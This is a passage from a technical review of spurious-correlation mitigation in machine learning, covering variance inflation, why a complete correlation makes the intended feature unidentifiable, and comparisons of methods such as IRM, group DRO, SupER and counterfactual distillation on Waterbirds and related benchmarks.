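where the two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. To estimate b₁, least squares can use only the part of X₁ that X₂ does not predict. This part has variance 1 − ρ², so the variance of the estimate is

σ² / [n(1 − ρ²)].

The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. If each feature is +1 or −1 equally often and the two conflict on a fraction q of the examples, then 1 − ρ² equals 4q(1 − q), so the factor depends only on how common conflicts are. A thousand examples with ρ = 0.99 contain about five conflicts and give an estimate of b₁ only as precise as 20 examples with uncorrelated features would give.

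Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use this factor to decide which features a predictor should keep. In their model, the label depends on one of two sets of features that are strongly correlated in training and uncorrelated in later use. Take the simplest case, with one feature in each set and the same variance in training and use. If the designer knows which feature is core, least squares on that feature alone has an expected excess error of σ²/n. If the designer does not know, the safest choice is to use both, provided the signal is strong enough for the sample size. The worst-case excess error is then

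2σ² / [n(1 − ρ²)].

This is about 10 times the error with a known core feature when ρ = 0.9 and about 100 times when ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the formula divides by zero. Using only one feature would be riskier, because if it is the wrong one, more data from the same source cannot remove the error. Knowing which feature is core therefore becomes more valuable as the correlation gets stronger.

### When the correlation is complete

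When β is zero, colour equals the label in every image. A predictor that outputs the colour bit is invariant because it has zero loss, which no classifier can improve on in any environment. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero at every λ. The digit alone is also invariant, but its loss is 0.375 because it disagrees with the label a quarter of the time. IRM therefore selects colour, regardless of the number of environments or examples. If the digit also matched every label, both predictors would have zero loss and the IRM objective would not favour either.

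No other method can recover the intended feature from such data alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Someone could use the same pictures and labels to train a background classifier, and the background would then be the core feature.

The thought experiment can be turned into a proof. Let task A be to name the bird and task B to name the background.

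1. Both tasks give every training picture the same label, so their training sets are identical.
2. A method that receives only the training set must return the same predictor for both tasks. If it makes random choices, it returns each predictor with the same probability.
3. For a waterbird on land, the correct answer in task A is the wrong answer in task B. Any prediction is right for exactly one of them, and the same holds for a landbird on water.

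On mismatched pictures, the expected accuracies therefore satisfy

accuracy in task A + accuracy in task B = 1.

No method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in both tasks. Dividing the pictures into environments does not help, because the division is the same in both tasks. Marking the background on every picture does not help either, because the marks would be identical to the labels, as would marks for the type of bird.

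A method can still do well on the bird task if it has a built-in bias towards bird features, for example from pretraining, but the same bias would make it do badly on the background task. When the correlation is complete, success therefore depends on information from outside the training set, such as counterexamples, unlabelled data, a description of the intended feature, or a prior assumption.

The lack of mismatched examples also makes some penalties impossible to compute. Park and colleagues analyse the worst-group error when two of the four groups are missing from training. The missing groups have the highest error if the classifier uses the spurious feature in the direction seen in training, and the other two groups do if it uses the feature in reverse. But their penalty is computed from the average difference between two backgrounds within the same class, which can't be measured when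 each class has only one background in the training set.

### Information that can break the tie

Labelled counterexamples are the most direct remedy, and people can sometimes create them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a generative model edits a picture until the biased classifier changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the class has changed. If only the background changed, the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. An earlier study used this method successfully with a complete correlation. The other methods that Delzer and Bender compare cannot run in that case, because group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples from every group, and the projection methods need both values of the spurious feature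 in at least one class.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can learn both interpretations of the labels when they also have unlabelled images in which the correlated features disagree, but a person still has to choose which interpretation to use.

Liu and colleagues supply a description instead. Their method, SupER, uses a superclass, a broader category that covers all the labels, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. It relies on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text:

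1. An encoder turns each picture into a set of features, which training divides into a relevant and an irrelevant part. A separate classifier predicts the label from each part.
2. CLIP receives the prompt "a bird" and produces a map of the pixels that support this description.
3. A penalty makes the relevant classifier depend on those pixels and the irrelevant classifier on the rest.
4. A further penalty on large weights encourages the relevant classifier to use many features instead of one, in line with the theory for the case where the core feature is unknown.
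5. After training, only the relevant classifier makes predictions.

The prompt is the same for every picture, so it does not reveal the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds and on a version with no mismatched training pictures.

| Method | 95% matched | 100% matched |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| IRM | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
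| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ERM on pictures with the background removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining do better than SupER when the data contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, but they lose most of their advantage over ERM when there are none. Without exceptions, SupER drops by less than five points and comes close to the result with the background removed. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with spurious backgrounds, SupER scored 79.9% and the next best method scored 54.1%.

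SupER needs a sufficiently specific superclass description. Replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered SupER's worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by 4.8 points on average. A superclass also cannot separate two properties of the same object. If every waterbird in the training set had winter plumage, "bird" would cover both the plumage and the shape of the beak.

A prior assumption can replace the description. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a spurious link is one that is unexpected under the pretrained model. If two properties were unrelated in the broad pretraining data but always occur together in the fine-tuning data, the unwanted property should produce the larger gradient, so the method can identify it without labels. This is plausible when the model has already learned the intended task. If the intended behaviour is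 new to the model, it could be the less expected of the two, and the method might remove it.

### Varying the strength and the complexity

When the spurious feature disagrees with the label on some examples, ordinary training can still learn the core feature without group labels, given enough time and data. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how long this takes. Their inputs are strings of +1 and −1. In one set of experiments, the core feature is the product of several chosen entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of fewer entries, which makes it easier to learn, and it agrees with the label on a fraction λ of examples. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight.) They trained a small network on a continuous supply of new examples.

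The time needed to learn the core feature changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

Qiu and colleagues explain part of the delay by what happens after the network has learned the spurious feature. It then gives the label suggested by that feature a probability of λ. The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong label, which is 1 − λ for matching examples and λ for exceptions. Weighted by their shares of the data, the two kinds contribute λ(1 − λ) each. Without a spurious feature, every example would contribute ½, so the signal for learning the core feature shrinks by a factor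 of

2λ(1 − λ) / ½ = 4λ(1 − λ).

The factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. It equals 1 − ρ², so a strong correlation reduces the training signal and the effective sample size in regression by the same factor. The derivation assumes that the rest of the network has learned almost nothing, and the slowdown is smaller later in training.

The network also retains the spurious feature after learning the core feature, especially when λ is high. The two features mostly occupy separate neurons, which helps explain why last-layer retraining works. In one experiment, the average last-layer weight on core neurons was 1.6 times that on spurious neurons. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised the ratio to 57.

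Feature complexity affects methods that infer groups from an early model's mistakes, because these methods work best when the network learns the spurious feature well before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues built a harder test by joining pictures of cats or dogs to pictures of trucks or cars, with the vehicle as the spurious feature. The network learned both features at about the same time, and the inferred minority group overlapped poorly with the true one. Worst-group accuracy was only 53% when the inferred group was given more weight.

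Delzer and Bender tested strong correlations with little data. The table below shows worst-group accuracy for the versions with 800 training images, 98% of which matched the spurious correlation, so each of the two minority groups had eight images. They started from networks without pretraining and gave true group labels to every method except counterfactual distillation, which does not use them. "Projection" removes the direction of the spurious feature and then continues training, while "gradient penalty" discourages the output from changing along that direction.

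| Task and spurious feature | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tumour; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |

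ERM failed most severely when the spurious feature was simple, such as a watermark, and least severely when it was gender, which is harder to recognize. The gradient penalty did better than last-layer retraining on three of the four tasks, but last-layer retraining had only 32 images, all of which the network had already trained on. Unlike the other methods, counterfactual distillation had help from a classifier trained on balanced data, which replaced the human expert.

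Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation set had only two images from each minority group, so a method's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A method that works in principle may still be hard to tune with so few minority images.

A strong correlation is less of a problem in a large dataset, because more exceptions remain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) selects a small, more balanced part of the training data. On a version of Colored MNIST with a 99.5% correlation, its method beat the next best selection method by more than 11%. A training set of 60,000 images would still have about 300 exceptions at that correlation, far more than Delzer and Bender had at 98%.

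### Methods compared

The table summarizes what each method can do in the three cases, assuming enough data in the first two.

| Method | Varying correlation | Constant correlation with exceptions | Complete correlation | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Favours the more accurate or simpler feature | Same | Same | None |
| Matching whole distributions | May keep the spurious feature | Cannot identify it | Cannot identify it | Environment labels |
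| Matching within label values | Can exclude the spurious feature | Cannot identify it | Cannot identify it | Environment labels |
| IRM, V-REx, Fishr | Can exclude the spurious feature | Same solution as ERM | Cannot exclude the spurious feature | Environment labels |
| Environment inference | Can work | Can work | No exceptions to separate | A reference model that relies on the spurious feature |
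| Group DRO, last-layer retraining | Can work | Can work | Missing groups | Group labels |
| LEACE | Loses more label signal as ρ rises | Same | Removes the label signal | Attribute labels |
| TC-LEACE, within-class distance penalty | Can work | Can work | Nothing to compare within a class | Attribute labels within each class |
| Cosine penalty | Penalizes even separate features | Same | Cannot separate the features | Attribute labels |
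| Dividing one classifier by another | Can work | Can work | Can require dividing zero by zero | A classifier that uses only the spurious feature |
| DivDis, D-BAT, ACE | Can work | Can work, often with a smaller gain | Can separate the features | Unlabelled data with conflicts, and a way to choose a predictor |
| SupER | Can work | Can work | Can work | A description that excludes the spurious feature, and a model that understands it |
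| Counterfactual distillation | Can work | Can work | Can work | A generative model and an expert |
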